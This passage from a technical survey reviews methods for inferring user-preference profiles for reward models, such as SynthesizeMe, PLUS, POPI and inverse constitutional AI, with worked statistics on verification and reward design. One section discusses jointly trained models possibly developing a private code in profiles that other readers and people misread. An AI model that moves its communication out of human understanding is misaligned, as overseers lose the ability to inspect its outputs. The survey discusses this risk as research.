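Some of this material seems to have reached the finished profiles. Ryan and colleagues print ten profiles of one PRISM user, who had discussed recipes, a television series about a football club and organised religion. But the profile from Gemini-2.5-Pro mentions "contemporary approaches", art and "creating positive change", which closely match the wording of the 70-billion-parameter model's instruction. A reader who took this profile as a summary of the user's choices would credit the user with some preferences that probably came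 from the prompt.

### Moving instructions and profiles between models

Despite these flaws, the instruction tuned with the largest Llama worked better for the smaller models than their own tuned instructions. In the full version of SynthesizeMe, it raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 3.7 points on Chatbot Arena and 1.9 on PRISM, and the 3-billion-parameter model's by 2.3 and 0.6 points, though both Arena gains are smaller than the error bars of about ±4 points.

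Ryan and colleagues also had one model prepare a user's whole prompt and another model, the judge, use it to predict the user's choices. A developer could then pay for a large model to prepare each prompt once and run a small judge every day, or save money by preparing the prompts with a small model. The choice of judge affected accuracy more than the choice of model that prepared the prompt. GPT-4o-mini was the best judge on PRISM and benefited even from prompts prepared by the 3-billion-parameter Llama. Prompts generally transferred well between models with more than 3 billion parameters, but on Chatbot Arena the 70-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy varied a lot depending on which model had prepared the prompt.

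These prompts contain past comparisons as well as profiles, and any capable model can learn from the comparisons directly. Successful transfer of the whole prompt therefore doesn't show that the profile would work equally well without the comparisons.

Ryan and colleagues also ran the method with seven models from the Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. It improved on the plain judge in 12 of 14 combinations of model and dataset. They repeated the Qwen experiments five times, and the improvement was statistically significant in three of the six Qwen combinations.

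### How often does a useless explanation survive?

An explanation that has nothing to do with the user passes a single check half the time, because there are only two answers to choose from. It passes four checks in a row with a probability of (1/2)^4, or 1 in 16. But a search that tries ten candidates and keeps the best gives luck ten opportunities. If the candidates guess at random and independently, the chance that at least one scores four out of four is:

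1 − (15/16)^10 ≈ 48%

On average, the best of the ten gets 3.45 of the four comparisons right. Its validation accuracy is therefore about 86%, but it will be right only 50% of the time on new choices.

A search can tolerate some candidates that score well by luck if it still tends to find a good one. Suppose one of the ten candidates captures the user's taste and predicts 80% of choices, while the other nine do no better than chance. The search picks the candidate with the highest score and breaks ties at random.

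| Validation comparisons | Chance that at least one of ten guessers gets all of them right | Chance that the search picks the good candidate over nine guessers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 16% |
| 2 | 94% | 25% |
| 4 | 48% | 39% |
| 8 | 4% | 59% |
| 16 | 0.02% | 82% |

Picking a candidate at random would find the good one 10% of the time. Verification does better than this even with one or two comparisons, the usual number for a Chatbot Arena user, but it still picks a useless candidate in most cases. With four comparisons, about what the median PRISM user has, it picks a useless one 61% of the time.

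Real candidates don't meet the assumptions exactly, because they draw on the same few explanations. This leaves fewer independent chances for one to succeed by luck, but also fewer chances to include a good explanation. PRISM comparisons can also share answers, which makes it easier to get all four right by luck than if the comparisons were unrelated.

Verification also favours explanations that are true of nearly everyone. If "values clear answers" predicts 70% of choices for the average rater, it passes all four checks 24% of the time, compared with 6% for a random guess. An explanation of this user's personal taste that is also right 70% of the time has the same chance, so passing doesn't show which kind an explanation is. Comparing each explanation with a shared reward model's predictions would help.

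A larger validation set is the most reliable remedy, but with a short history it leaves fewer comparisons for inferring the profile. Leave-one-out testing reduces this conflict. For Petra, the method would infer a profile from five of her choices and predict the sixth, then repeat until it had predicted each choice once. This gives six tests instead of two but takes six times as much computation. If the six profiles were inconsistent, that would also suggest that her history doesn't firmly support any of them.

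Repeated sampling has limited benefits. The chance that at least one random candidate scores perfectly on four comparisons rises from 48% with ten candidates to 72% with 20, so extra candidates are useful only if they include better explanations. Asking the judge to predict the same comparison several times can show whether a success was due to the judge's inconsistency. With greedy decoding, this requires changing the prompt, such as by reversing the order of the answers. However, repeating the test can't show whether an explanation fits the user's four choices only by coincidence.

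Another option is to subtract from a profile's score for each additional statement, because there are more possible long profiles and so more of them fit the choices by chance. About three of 100 irrelevant features would fit all six of Petra's choices by chance, but there are 19,800 ways to combine two likes or dislikes from the same 100 features. If each combination also predicts choices at random, about 310 of them fit all six choices, and it takes about 15 comparisons to bring the expected number below one.

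Such a penalty would discourage a profile like "likes short, cheerful answers about science, except when asking about the law", but it would also favor short platitudes. It would not help choose between "likes short answers" and "likes plain words", because the two are equally simple.

### Fixed questions

An earlier method reduces the number of possible explanations by deciding in advance what to look for. In *Guided Profile Generation Improves Personalization with LLMs*, Zhang (2024) has a language model answer one fixed question about a person's history, then write a profile from the history and the answer, with no verification step. For tweets, the question is which of capitalisation, emoji, abbreviation and punctuation is most distinctive. For purchases, the model lists the category of each product.

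The restriction makes accidental matches much less likely. If a method considered only four features of Petra's answers, the expected number that fit all six choices by chance would be about 0.1 instead of three. But if those four features were the ones in the tweet question, the method would miss the length and vocabulary of the answers. SynthesizeMe lets the model propose any feature, which makes the method more flexible but more dependent on verification.

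In Zhang's purchase task, GPT-3.5 had to pick which of four products a person had bought. The average history contained about seven products. Accuracy was 47.6% with the history alone, 55.0% when a profile written without guidance was added, and 65.1% with a guided profile. In a separate count of outcomes, the share of wrong answers was similar with the history alone (32.4%) and with the guided profile (31.2%), but the share of cases in which the model declined to answer fell from 26.2% to 4.8%. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the model answering more often. Random guesses in the cases it no longer declined would have been right only about a quarter of the time, but correct answers rose by slightly more than refusals fell, which suggests that the model was not simply guessing.

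Fixed questions can also lead the model to give answers for which it has little evidence. In another task, Zhang has the model fill in categories such as pets, family, possessions and gender from a person's Reddit comments before it writes the profile. In the published example, the model gives "Cat" under pets, although the only comment shown about a cat is a reply to someone else whom a cat had adopted. Zhang prints only part of the comment history, so the rest may contain better evidence. On this task, guided profiles did no better than the raw comments.

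### Checking one statement at a time

SynthesizeMe tests whole sets of explanations, so one good explanation can carry a bad one through. A method called PREDICT avoids this by checking each statement separately. It infers preferences from examples of what a user did or wrote, rather than from choices between two answers. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2024), in *PREDICT*, describe the procedure as follows:

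1. A language model performs the user's task, such as writing an email, with the current description of the user's preferences. It starts with no description.
2. The model compares its version with what the user wrote and revises the description to account for the differences. It then tries again, up to three times for each example.
3. The model splits the description into single statements. "Write as if the events could happen, with emojis" becomes one statement about conditional phrasing and another about emojis.
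4. For each statement, the model rates several of the user's examples from −2, if the example strongly contradicts the statement, to +2, if it strongly confirms it. A statement is dropped if its average is below 0.25, after at least two such checks.

The repeated attempts let the method generate contrasts that a fixed history of choices may not contain. For example, if the model writes a short email in technical language and the user's version is short and plain, the difference suggests that the user's preference concerns vocabulary rather than length.

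Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested PREDICT in a simple grid game and on writing emails and article summaries. In the game, simulated users collect objects with the colours and shapes they like. In the writing tasks, GPT-4o plays users with fixed writing preferences. Scores run from 0, for a model given no preferences, to 100, for a model given the user's true preferences. The final check added 7.0 points in the game, 5.2 on emails and 1.6 on summaries, according to the paper's results table, although its text swaps the last two figures. With only five runs per version, none of these gains is clearly larger than the variation between runs.

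Splitting the description into statements didn't clearly improve the writing, but it made results more consistent. If one part of an unsplit description is wrong, the method may keep the error or discard the whole description, including the correct parts.

The same group then developed PROSE (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025, *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*), which allows up to five rounds of revision and uses a threshold between 0.25 and 0.75, depending on the language model. Across four models, they found that comparing and revising drafts improved the writing by 14.8 points over a version that inferred preferences from the user's text alone. Checking the statements against earlier examples added only 1.7 points to writing quality and 1.5 to the similarity between the inferred and true preferences. The complete method used about six times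 as many tokens as a version with one inference and no checks.

To find out why the check added so little, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues examined which statements it removed. Some matched what the model would do anyway, such as "be concise and direct". Others, such as an instruction to include personal details about characters, applied to only one text, and the model ignored them in later tasks. These statements rarely contradicted the user's true preferences, so removing them had little effect on the writing.

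The same statements could do more damage in a reward model. Adding "be concise and direct" to the profile may not change the behaviour of a model that already writes concisely, but a judge may apply the statement to every pair in which one answer is longer, even when the user doesn't care about length. The small gains in PROSE are therefore not good evidence that verification has little value for scoring. SynthesizeMe doesn't show how much verification helps either, because all five versions that Ryan and colleagues tested include it.

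Checking each statement separately would not resolve the ambiguity in Petra's history, because "likes short answers" and "likes plain words" would both get high ratings and stay in the profile. Keeping both is still better than choosing one arbitrarily. When she asks about black holes, the two statements favour different answers, so a judge that reads both has reason not to be confident about which she will prefer.

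## Can a model be trained to write profiles that predict choices?

SynthesizeMe searches for a good profile one user at a time, without training the language model that writes it. Researchers can instead train the profile writer on many users. The writer turns a user's history into a profile, and a second model, the reader, uses the profile to predict a choice that wasn't in the writer's input. Training makes the writer more likely to produce profiles that lead to good predictions. The reader can be a reward model, a judge or a chatbot.

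Training on other users' choices can teach a model which parts of a history usually matter. Petra's six choices fit "likes short answers" and "likes plain words" equally well, and training can't change that. But if most users with similar histories turn out to care about length, the model can learn to mention length in profiles like hers. This is still a guess about Petra, but it is based on evidence from other users.

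### Turning a prediction into a reward

Neural networks usually learn by calculating how a small change to each weight would affect the error. This calculation can't pass through a written profile, because the writer model must choose between separate words and can't change a word by a small amount. Researchers therefore use reinforcement learning. The writer model samples a profile, the reader model's prediction determines a numerical reward, and training makes profiles with above-average rewards more likely.

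*RLPF* (Wu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to predict which films, books and places people would choose next. A small Gemini model writes a profile from a list of 50 items and the user's ratings. A larger Gemini model with fixed weights then uses only the profile to predict which of four options the user chose next. The reward is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty if the profile is too long. A second penalty keeps the small model from drifting too far from its original way of writing.

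Training raised accuracy from 60.7% to 71.9% for films, from 66.4% to 70.9% for books and from 48.3% to 56.0% for places, where guessing gives 25%. It also improved results on 16 of 19 other tests, such as naming a user's favourite genre or predicting choices in another product category. But when Wu and colleagues instead rewarded the writer for profiles that predicted the favourite genre, genre predictions improved by 25% relative to the untrained writer, while next-item predictions got 7% worse.

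A right-or-wrong reward also favours profiles that claim more than the history supports. Suppose 60 of every 100 users with a history like Petra's choose by length and 40 by vocabulary. A reader told "likes short answers" gives the short answer an 80% chance, and one told "likes plain words" gives the plain answer an 80% chance. If the profile contains both statements and they favour different answers, the reader gives each answer a 50% chance. Writing "likes short answers" for all these users predicts 60% of such choices correctly, so the reward favours it over the profile with both statements.

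The logarithm of the probability given to the user's actual choice is a better reward because it penalizes confident mistakes. For the single statement, it averages 0.6 × ln 0.8 + 0.4 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.78. For the two statements together, it is ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the more cautious profile earns a higher reward. The single statement earns more only if it is true of about two-thirds or more of these users.

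### Training the reward model at the same time

Nam, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use this logarithmic reward in a method called PLUS. It trains the writer and the reward model together to reduce the same loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, winner | z) − r(x, loser | z))

Here z is a profile that the writer has sampled after reading the user's history. The loss is the usual Bradley-Terry penalty with a profile added to the input. Each round of training has four steps:

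1. The writer reads a batch of histories and writes a profile for each user.
2. The reward model uses each profile to score the two answers in another comparison by the same user. The profile's reward is the negative of the loss. If the user's actual choice scores 1 point higher than the other answer, the reward is −0.31, and if it scores 1 point lower, the reward is −1.31.
3. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update, adjusts the writer towards profiles with higher rewards.
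4. The reward model trains on the same comparisons with the new profiles in its input.

The reward for a given profile changes as the reward model learns, which can make training unstable. Nam and colleagues chose PPO because it has worked well on other problems where rewards keep changing, but they warn that results may still be sensitive to the learning rate and similar settings.

The PLUS experiments used UF-P-2, UF-P-4, PRISM and a simple dataset called Pets, in which half of the simulated users prefer answers about dogs and half prefer answers about cats. In a harder version of Pets, the models train on cats and dogs, but the test users prefer birds or rabbits. Each history contains only two to four comparisons. The table shows pairwise accuracy in percent for a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters, combined with a 3-billion-parameter writer in the methods that use one.

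| Information given to the reward model | Pets | Pets, new animals | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PRISM, known users | PRISM, new users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2 | 49.5 | 58.1 | 53.5 | 59.8 | 62.9 |
| User embedding | 100 | 44.8 | 58.4 | 54.2 | 60.4 | 59.1 |
| Raw examples | 100 | 72.5 | 59.6 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.6 |
| Profile from an untrained writer | 96.2 | 85.8 | 59.9 | 56.9 | 61.3 | 62.3 |
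| Profile from PLUS | 99.8 | 93.7 | 69.4 | 62.1 | 62.9 | 59.7 |
| True or self-reported preferences | 100 | 100 | 69.1 | 70.6 | 62.6 | 62.3 |

The Pets profiles show what the writer learns. Before training, one described a user who liked "affectionate and playful qualities in pets", which fits dogs and cats equally well. After training, another described a user "interested in information about cat behavior and properties". Users in the training data chose by kind of animal, and the trained writer also applied this pattern to birds and rabbits. However, the untrained writer reached 85.8% on these new animals, and its error bars overlap with the trained writer's, at about ±10 points.

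On UF-P-2, PLUS did as well as a reward model that was given each user's true preference, so its remaining errors probably come from misjudging which answer is more honest or helpful rather than from the profiles. On UF-P-4, PLUS scored 8.5 points lower than the model given the true preferences. The shared reward model scored 58% on UF-P-2. We would expect 50% if the test included every pair once for each user, so the test set probably isn't balanced in that way.

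Some of the paper's headline percentages don't match its tables. The abstract claims that PLUS improves accuracy by 11–77% relative to a reward model without user information. The 11% matches a rise from 56.3% to 62.5% on UF-P-4 with a larger reward model, which is about 6 percentage points. The 77% refers to Pets, but accuracy there rose from 44.2% to 99.8%, an improvement of 126%, or 56 points. The paper also claims a 25% improvement over the best rival for new users and topics, but the rise from 72.5% to 93.7% is 29%, or 21 points. The abstract's 72% is the share of cases in which another reward model scored GPT-4o's answers written with a PLUS profile above its ordinary ones, not an accuracy.

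The results for real people are much weaker. For PRISM participants whose other conversations were in the training data, PLUS was 3.1 points more accurate than the reward model without user information. For 308 new participants, it was 3.2 points less accurate than that model, and it also did worse than the untrained writer. These results are uncertain, since even the known users had only about 1,000 test comparisons, which gives each of their accuracy figures a 95% interval of roughly ±3 points. The results don't show that training the writer helps with new people. Nam and colleagues suggest that 1,000 training users are too few to cover the variety of preferences in PRISM.

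PLUS's writer can also work without rejected answers. With only the simulated users' chosen answers as input, accuracy was 68.3% on UF-P-2 and 62.5% on UF-P-4, almost the same as with full comparisons. This could be useful in ordinary chats, where people usually see only one answer. But honesty and helpfulness may be easier to recognise in a single answer than a preference like Petra's, which shows up mainly in the contrast with what she rejected.

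### Keeping the reader fixed

On UF-P-2, training the writer and the reward model together reached 69.4%, while training only the reward model reached 59.9% with a fixed writer and 59.3% when that writer was GPT-4o. On UF-P-4, joint training beat GPT-4o by only 1 to 2 points. The writer may have learned to include better information, or joint training may have produced wording that works only for this pair of models.

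Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *POPI*, reduce the second risk by keeping the reader fixed while the writer learns. They can then train the reader in an optional second stage. Their reader is a chatbot that must write answers for the user, so it has no separate reward score. Instead, POPI uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which calculates a score from the chatbot's own probabilities:

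score(y) = β × log(P(y | x, z) / P_ref(y | x))

P_ref is the probability that the original chatbot would write answer y without a profile, and β sets the scale of the scores. In the first stage, the score therefore measures how much more or less likely the profile makes an answer. If β is 0.1 and the profile raises the natural logarithm of the chosen answer's probability by 10 without changing the rejected answer's probability, the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one. The loss is then −log σ(1), or 0.31, and the profile's reward is −0.31.

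POPI trains the writer with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The writer produces eight profiles from the same history, and GRPO compares each profile's reward with the group's average. If the average were −0.6, training would make a profile with a reward of −0.5 more likely and one with a reward of −0.7 less likely. Because GRPO uses the group's average as the baseline, it doesn't need the extra model that PPO uses to estimate the expected reward.

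Chen and colleagues tested POPI mainly on simulated users. ELIX users want scientific explanations at one of five educational levels, Review users want reviews with a particular sentiment and length, and Roleplay users have detailed personal descriptions. Each history contains four comparisons, or eight in Roleplay. Accuracy here is the share of target comparisons in which adding the profile shifts the chatbot's probabilities towards the preferred answer, so 50% means the profile doesn't help overall.

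With a fixed reader, training the writer raised this accuracy from 55.6% to 71.5% on ELIX and from 51.9% to 91.8% on Review, but only from 53.3% to 54.8% on Roleplay. The ELIX profiles also shrank from an average of 536 tokens (words or parts of words) to 53. An untrained writer told to be brief reached only 55.8%, so the improvement came from the profiles' content, not their length.

The gains are largest where one or two simple traits determine a user's choices. In Roleplay, by contrast, the comparisons cover many subjects and often have little to do with the traits that matter in the test. POPI also did poorly on AlignX, a dataset based on forum discussions. When the histories contained only comparisons, its profiles reached 50.2% with a fixed reader, no better than with no profile, and 52.5% when the reader was also trained.

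### Updating a profile as new choices arrive

PLUS and POPI write a profile from a fixed history, but users keep making choices. In *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) train a model called AlignXplore+ to revise an existing profile. It reads the old profile and the new comparisons, then writes a replacement, so it doesn't have to reread the user's whole history.

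AlignXplore+ first learns to imitate profiles produced by a generate-and-verify method, then begins reinforcement learning. A larger language model writes a separate profile to predict each of several later choices, without seeing which option the user picked. The researchers discard the profiles that predict wrongly and have the larger model merge the rest. They keep the merged profile only if it correctly predicts at least 80% of the choices used to check it.

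In reinforcement learning, a profile's reward r is the probability that a fixed reader gives to the user's actual choice. An early profile also gets credit for the updated profiles that follow:

R(early) = r(early) + γ × average R(updated)

The number γ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the later profiles count. If an early profile earns 0.70, the later ones average 0.80 and γ is 0.5, the total is 1.10. This extra credit from later profiles encourages the writer to keep information that doesn't help with the next choice but may be useful later. Without it, accuracy on AlignX fell from 73.7% to 71.0% when the writer updated its profiles, and from 75.0% to 73.7% when it read the full history at once.

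Updating lowered average accuracy across nine tests to 73.2%, from 75.1% with the full history. The tests involve a single update, halfway through the history, so they don't show whether errors would build up over dozens of revisions.

Training also helped mostly on data like the training data. With full histories, AlignXplore+ reached 75.0% accuracy on AlignX, compared with 62.7% for the untrained model of the same size. On three unfamiliar tests, which concerned how informative, expert or friendly an answer should be, training changed accuracy by −1.2 to +3.0 points.

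### Profiles that only one reader understands

If the model that writes profiles is trained together with the reward model that reads them, a profile can lead to accurate predictions and still mislead a person. In UF-P-2, a profile only has to distinguish users who prefer honesty from users who prefer helpfulness. The writer could use "likes detail" for every user who prefers honesty and "likes brevity" for every user who prefers helpfulness. A reward model trained on these profiles would learn what the phrases stand for, but a person or another model would interpret them literally.

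Chen and colleagues also trained the writer and reader in alternation for several rounds, using a chatbot with 1 billion parameters. The jointly trained writer's profiles gave 79.4% accuracy with the reader trained alongside it, about the same as the 80.2% from POPI's usual two stages. With the original, untrained reader, however, its profiles gave only 57.8%, compared with 69.4% for profiles from the usual method. GPT-4o, judging with access to the user's true description, preferred answers written with the jointly trained writer's profiles over answers written without a profile in only 17% of cases.

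This is good evidence that joint training can produce profiles that don't work for other readers, but it doesn't prove that the models developed a code. The profiles averaged 2,048 tokens, which suggests that nearly all ran to a length limit, and the original reader may simply have performed poorly on such long text. PLUS prompts the writer for profiles of under 50 or 100 words and penalises it for drifting from its original style, so it may avoid the problem.

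Nam and colleagues gave PLUS profiles of PRISM users to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, and asked them to predict the users' choices. The table shows the models' accuracy in percent without and with a profile.

| Test comparisons | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Known users, conversations about values | 65.7 → 77.3 | 75.5 → 78.7 |
| Known users, controversial subjects | 52.2 → 73.0 | 69.1 → 72.3 |
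| New users | 65.9 → 72.1 | 74.4 → 74.4 |

The profiles clearly contain information that GPT-4o can use. But the experiment doesn't compare them with profiles from an untrained writer, so it doesn't show that training made the profiles more useful. It also doesn't include UF-P-2, where joint training had its largest effect and a private code would be easiest to learn.

Methods with a fixed reader have passed stronger tests. Chen and colleagues gave POPI's profiles to eight other language models and had GPT-4o compare the answers each model wrote with and without a profile. On ELIX, answers written with POPI's trained profiles won 70.8% of the time on average, compared with 55.8% for profiles from an untrained writer. On Review, the figures were 79.9% and 54.3%. On Roleplay, training raised the average only from 47.6% to 52.6%, and both Mistral models did worse with the trained profiles than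 with the untrained writer's. Claude 4 Sonnet's answers with a trained profile won only 37.6% of the time, so the profile made them worse.

RLPF's gains also held for a different reader, PaLM 2, whose accuracy in predicting the next film rose from 57.8% to 67.4%. Liu and colleagues tested two other readers. On AlignX, profiles from the trained writer beat those from the untrained writer by 13 to 18 points, but the average gain was only 1 to 2 points for choosing between answers in unfamiliar datasets.

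A profile that works for several models can still confuse a person. Chen and colleagues found that 99.8% of the tokens in POPI's ELIX profiles were common English words, which rules out gibberish but not odd or contradictory statements. One profile describes the preferred answers as having "Basic technical accuracy, but may lack technical jargon or technical accuracy". The user was a simulated preteen who presumably wanted simple but accurate explanations.

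### General preferences and topics

A model trained to write profiles may also learn to add statements that are true of most users. RLPF's profile of one Amazon customer correctly mentions historical fiction, mysteries and thrillers, but adds that the customer likes books that are "well-written and engaging". All five PRISM profiles that Nam and colleagues print mention detail, although the researchers chose three of them to illustrate users who value it.

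The mathematics of POPI's loss shows why such statements can earn a reward. Chen and colleagues divide the loss into three parts:

loss = reader's error + uncertainty given the prompt alone − information in the profile about the choice

Advice that would be the same in any profile adds no information about the individual, but it can still reduce the reader's error, as it can with a prompted judge. If the reader is fixed, the writer can therefore earn rewards by including generic advice. In PLUS, the reward model is trained jointly with the writer and can learn general preferences from the training data, so the writer gains less by repeating them. However, joint training also makes the writer and the reward model more likely to develop a private code.

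Part of GPT-4o's improvement with PLUS profiles could come from general information about what the average participant prefers. For new users, GPT-4.1 without a profile was more accurate than GPT-4o with one, and adding the profile didn't improve GPT-4.1's accuracy. GPT-4.1 may already predict the average participant's preferences without a profile, though a stronger model might also infer more about the individual from the conversation itself. Giving every user the same typical profile would help distinguish these explanations.

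Profiles may also predict choices by naming topics instead of describing how a user likes questions answered. In RLPF, the three wrong options are random items, so naming a genre may be enough to identify the right one. In Pets, the user's preference is for a topic. For UltraFeedback and PRISM, PLUS instructs the writer not to focus on topics, but the reward doesn't penalise profiles that do.

Liu and colleagues tested whether profiles transfer between tasks. They used profiles based on choices between answers in the AlignX dataset to predict which news articles people would click on in another dataset, MIND. Accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 57.9% for profiles from the untrained model. But no users appear in both datasets, so the researchers paired different people whose histories had similar text and used one person's profile to predict the other's choices. The predictions could have been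 accurate because the profiles recorded shared interests, such as sport or politics, even if they captured no preference specific to one person. In the opposite direction, from news clicks to choices between answers, accuracy was 51.1%, which is close to chance.

Topics are less useful to a reward model that compares answers to the same prompt, because both answers are usually about the same subject. They can still help indirectly, for example if people who ask about programming tend to prefer shorter answers. This pattern may improve predictions for programmers as a group, but it will be wrong for a programmer who likes long explanations.

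## Can a user's taste be broken into separate written statements?

A profile can be a single paragraph about the user, or a list of statements that each concern one attribute of an answer, such as its length, tone, depth or values. A list can also give each attribute a weight, which makes explicit how to resolve conflicts between them. Without weights, a profile such as "Likes short answers and plain words" leaves the judge to decide what to do when the shorter answer is the more technical one. A user who disagrees with one weight can also change it without changing the others.

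The simplest way to combine the attributes is to add them up:

r_u(x, y) = w_u,1·a_1(x, y) + … + w_u,K·a_K(x, y)

Here a_k is the answer's score on attribute k, which is the same for all users, and w_u,k is how much user u cares about that attribute. A negative weight means the user dislikes it. Reward factorisation has the same form, but its reward functions are learned and may not correspond to attributes we can name.

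In this additive form, an attribute counts for the same amount whatever the rest of the answer is like. The form can't represent someone who enjoys jokes only in short answers unless "short and funny" is added as a separate attribute. It also misses any taste that isn't on the list. *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (2026), which models purchases at an online wine retailer, therefore adds a learned term for what the named attributes leave out.

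### Estimating Petra's weights

Suppose an answer gets 1 point for being short and 1 point for using plain words. In all six of Petra's comparisons, the answer she chose scores one point higher on both attributes, so the model gives each choice the probability σ(w_short + w_plain). We can learn about the sum of the two weights from her choices, but not how to divide it between them.

| Weight on shortness | Weight on plain words | Probability of each choice she made | Probability that she picks the short, technical answer about black holes |
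|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 95% | 50% |
| 0 | 3 | 95% | 5% |

Weights of 5 and −2 fit her history equally well, although they would mean that Petra dislikes plain words.

Statisticians often deal with this by penalising large weights. If the penalty is the sum of the squared weights, the equal split has the smaller penalty, because 1.5² + 1.5² is 4.5 and 3² is 9. But this result comes from the choice of penalty, not from anything Petra did. Her choice between the two answers about black holes would provide evidence. If the three rows of the table are equally likely at first and she picks the long, plain answer, the probability of the last row rises from 33% to 63% and that of the first row falls to 3%. Another option is to collect the user's reasons along with the choices, as in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026).

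Attributes with different names can overlap even more than length and vocabulary do. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, had a language model write pairs of answers that differed in one concept, then used the average difference between them inside a reward model as that concept's direction. The directions for "safety" and "values" had a cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means the same direction. The eleven concepts had an effective rank of about 3.5, so they contained roughly as much variety as three or four unrelated concepts. Eleven separate weights would therefore mostly divide the same three or four quantities in different ways.

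An attribute's name doesn't fully determine what a model measures, either. When two language models wrote example pairs from identical instructions, the two resulting directions for "creativity" had a similarity of 0.95, but those for "repetition" had a similarity of −0.25. A weight on "repetition" could therefore have the opposite effect if a different model had written the examples.

### Finding attributes in a dataset

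Researchers can choose the attributes themselves or extract them from recorded choices. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, do the latter. In constitutional AI, a model follows written principles when it judges answers. The inverse method starts from the judgments and looks for principles that would reproduce them, such as "select the more polite output". It has five steps:

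1. A language model reads a comparison, including which answer won, and proposes principles that could explain the choice.
2. A clustering algorithm groups similar principles.
3. The method picks one principle at random from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to every comparison and votes for the first answer, the second answer or "not relevant".
5. The method drops principles that don't help to reproduce the choices or that apply to fewer than 10% of comparisons. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top few.

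Unlike SynthesizeMe, this method shows the model the winner before asking for an explanation, so it relies on later testing and filtering to remove explanations that merely sound right. Without those steps, performance fell on all the datasets in the comparison. Verification clearly helped more here than in PROSE.

Findeis and colleagues tested whether the principles could override a judge model's existing preferences by reversing the human choices in the AlpacaEval dataset. They derived principles from 65 reversed choices and tested them on another 65. GPT-4o's choices matched 27% of the reversed choices without the principles and 66% with them. The principles did not improve results on the original choices, which GPT-4o already predicted well.

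Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, find the attributes numerically and name them afterwards. They turn the two answers in each pair into lists of numbers and subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, about four of which are active for any one pair. A language model describes each feature after reading five pairs in which it is strong, and another model checks the description on 300 other pairs. A regression then estimates how much each feature raises or lowers an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant. The regression is additive and uses one set of weights for the whole dataset.

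Across seven datasets, the features achieved 67% of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over guessing. In part of Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by people in five countries, raters explained why they preferred an answer. When a language model checked these explanations against the features, 60.4% matched at least one of the four active features, while 33.3% matched at least one of four inactive features picked at random. Movva and colleagues caution that the features may not have caused the choices.

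They also compared their method with inverse constitutional AI, taking ten attributes per method from each of five datasets. Of the 50 attributes from their method, 43 significantly predicted people's choices, compared with 28 of the 50 from inverse constitutional AI. The principles from inverse constitutional AI were usually broader, such as answering directly and with specifics.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) extracts readable attributes from a general reward model, and *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) learns a user's criteria from text the user has written.

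### From datasets to individuals

How well an attribute predicts choices across a dataset doesn't show whether individuals differ on it. Findeis and colleagues found that the principle of selecting the "overly lengthy" answer agreed with 57.7% of the PRISM choices to which it applied. This could happen if everyone picks the longer answer slightly more often than not, in which case there is nothing to personalise. It could also happen if about 58% of people always pick the longer answer and the rest never do, in which case a personal weight would be very useful.

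Findeis and colleagues also wrote three principles for each of two Chatbot Arena users with different preferences, who had made 9 and 12 choices. Each user's principles helped a judge reproduce that user's choices but not the other's. With so little data, the researchers had to test the principles on the same choices they were written from, so some may have fitted by chance. They also compared two regional groups in PRISM and found that one group's principles favoured concise answers while the other's often favoured more detail, but this comparison has the same problem.

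Movva and colleagues have better evidence about individuals. They gave each rater in Community Alignment a personal weight for each feature and estimated how much the weights varied between raters. Raters differed most on the use of paragraphs instead of bulleted lists. The average weight for this feature was −0.37, so most raters preferred lists, but the standard deviation was 0.42, almost twice that of any other feature. The researchers estimate that 18% of raters prefer paragraphs.

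They then personalised only this weight, starting from the average and adjusting it using up to 16 of the rater's conversations. This improved predictions of the rater's other choices by up to 1.1% on AUC, a measure of how well a model separates preferred answers from rejected ones. With few conversations, the gains were larger when they picked ones whose answers differed most in this respect. They had too little data per rater to estimate many personal weights at once.

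Eldagla and colleagues estimated several weights for each person, using learned, unnamed attributes. They modeled each user's weights as the population average plus a personal deviation, then measured how much the deviations helped. On Community Alignment, removing all the deviations changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. On PRISM, a user's own weights predicted their choices about as well as another user's weights did. For 60 new Community Alignment raters, personal weights based on five comparisons were 1.2 percentage points less accurate than the average weights.

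The method can find personal taste when the taste is strong and takes a form the model can represent. When the researchers altered the PRISM data to contain two groups with opposite preferences, accuracy on held-out choices rose from 54% to 83%. They note that real preferences could be weaker than these or take a form that doesn't fit the model.

These findings are compatible with the small gain from personalising the weight on paragraphs. That feature was chosen because raters disagreed about it, and it required only one extra number per person. Ten weights per person require much more evidence, and most of them may be for attributes on which people hardly differ.

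### P-GenRM: new criteria for every prompt

A language model can also write the weights directly, without fitting them to a user's choices. This is how P-GenRM works, a generative reward model from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*. It reads a new prompt, two answers and three of the user's past comparisons. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It describes the user's likely preferences in this situation.
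2. It turns them into criteria, with percentage weights that add up to 100.
3. It scores both answers from 1 to 10 on every criterion.
4. It multiplies the scores by the weights and adds them up.

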